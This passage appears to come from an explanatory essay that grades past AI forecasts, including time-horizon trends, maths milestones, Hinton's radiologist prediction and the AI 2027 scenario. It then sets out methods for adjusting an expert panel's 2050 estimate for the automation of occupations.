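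Cotra made a similar choice in January when forecasting the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra chose 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40, because it wasn't clear whether the faster recent growth would last. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's strong result, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is already at the top of the January range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 80 hours at the end of December. That would make January's forecast too low, and March's may be slightly too high.

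AI's breakthroughs in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2050, 27 years later. Respondents a year later put it around 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

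### Forecasts that were too fast

Predictions that AI would replace experts have done much worse. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as a miss. It also counts three others as misses: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, and only the olympiad gold had come true. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and bold claims with close deadlines fail more often than cautious ones.

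Hinton's prediction combined several steps, and a forecaster can be right about the most impressive step but badly wrong about whether AI will replace the workers. Suppose someone in 2016 had been 80% sure that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, 50% sure that it could then do the rest of a radiologist's job, and 50% sure that hospitals and the law would then let it. That person should have given AI only a 20% chance of replacing radiologists.

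*AI 2027* was too fast by a smaller margin. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that the real world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. They were grading their own work and had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, but they were open about clear misses. For instance, the scenario had China bringing its AI projects together by mid-2026, and they found no sign of this. The scenario was too slow in one respect. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

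The scenario looks much less accurate when compared with in-house work. By Naam's comparison, its time horizons were 111 times those OpenAI achieved on its own tasks. That gap is nearly seven doublings, or about two years even at the fastest recent pace METR has reported. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. The scenario is therefore slightly too fast, far too fast or too slow, depending on the measure.

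Expectations have since shifted towards earlier dates. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

### Do errors on benchmarks carry over to occupations?

Forecasters made their largest errors on tests and smaller ones on questions about ordinary work. On FrontierMath, the best score was about three times what even a relatively bullish forecaster expected. Most forecasters expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. Most also expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Predictions that AI would replace workers were too early. These are only a few questions, but they give no reason to think that someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics will also underestimate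 how fast it will change law firms.

Cotra gives a reason why AI might still go quite suddenly from passing tests to doing whole jobs. Few projects need a year of unbroken thought, and many are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. An AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the tasks. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. It could work for a surprising amount of software, but may be harder to apply to legal work, which involves negotiations and clients as well as documents.

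The errors on benchmarks also weren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, and that forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A single wrong guess about the trend would lead a forecaster to underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. Misses that share a cause are much weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses.

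### How far to shift a forecast

The simplest correction is to multiply the wait predicted by a new forecast by the ratio of actual to expected waits in past forecasts. The table does this for the panel's median of 2050, about 24 years after the survey.

| Past forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | The panel's 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | About 29 years | About 2 years | Around the end of 2027 |
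| Todd's forecast of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | About 5 years | About 1 year (94%) | About 2031 |
| *AI 2027*, at 75% of its pace | 12 months | 16 months | 2058 |
| AI outperforms radiologists | 5 years | More than 10 years so far | After 2074 |

The answer depends almost entirely on which past forecast looks most similar. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the closest in subject, since the panel's question is also about occupations, but it concerned the AI of 2016, which could read images but couldn't hold a conversation.

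A better method is to correct only the part of a forecast that past errors apply to. Suppose an expert predicts a wait of 24 years, with 12 for AI to become able to do the work and 12 more for the hardest occupations, commercial release and the panel's agreement. If experts have overestimated how long AI takes to become able by a factor of three, the first 12 years become four and the date moves from 2050 to 2042. If ability accounts for 20 of the 24 years, the date moves to about 2037. A shift of around a decade therefore seems easier to defend than the extremes in the table, though the split is a guess and the panel didn't ask for one.

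The correction should also leave out errors that forecasters have already fixed. Todd made more accurate forecasts after fixing the mistake about the trend at the end of 2025, and shifting those later forecasts again would count the same error twice. The panel as a whole has changed less. It rates AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

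Corrections for unknown errors can go wrong too. Lifland once moved a model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and in August still thought the later date looked more accurate. Three months later, Lifland and the other forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Few of the forecasts that people can score so far concern whole occupations. In 2025, the panel forecast white-collar employment in the United States. The median expert expected it to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Employment could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could rise even if AI did most of the expert work. But the result would test the panel's forecasting on jobs, where it still has almost no record.
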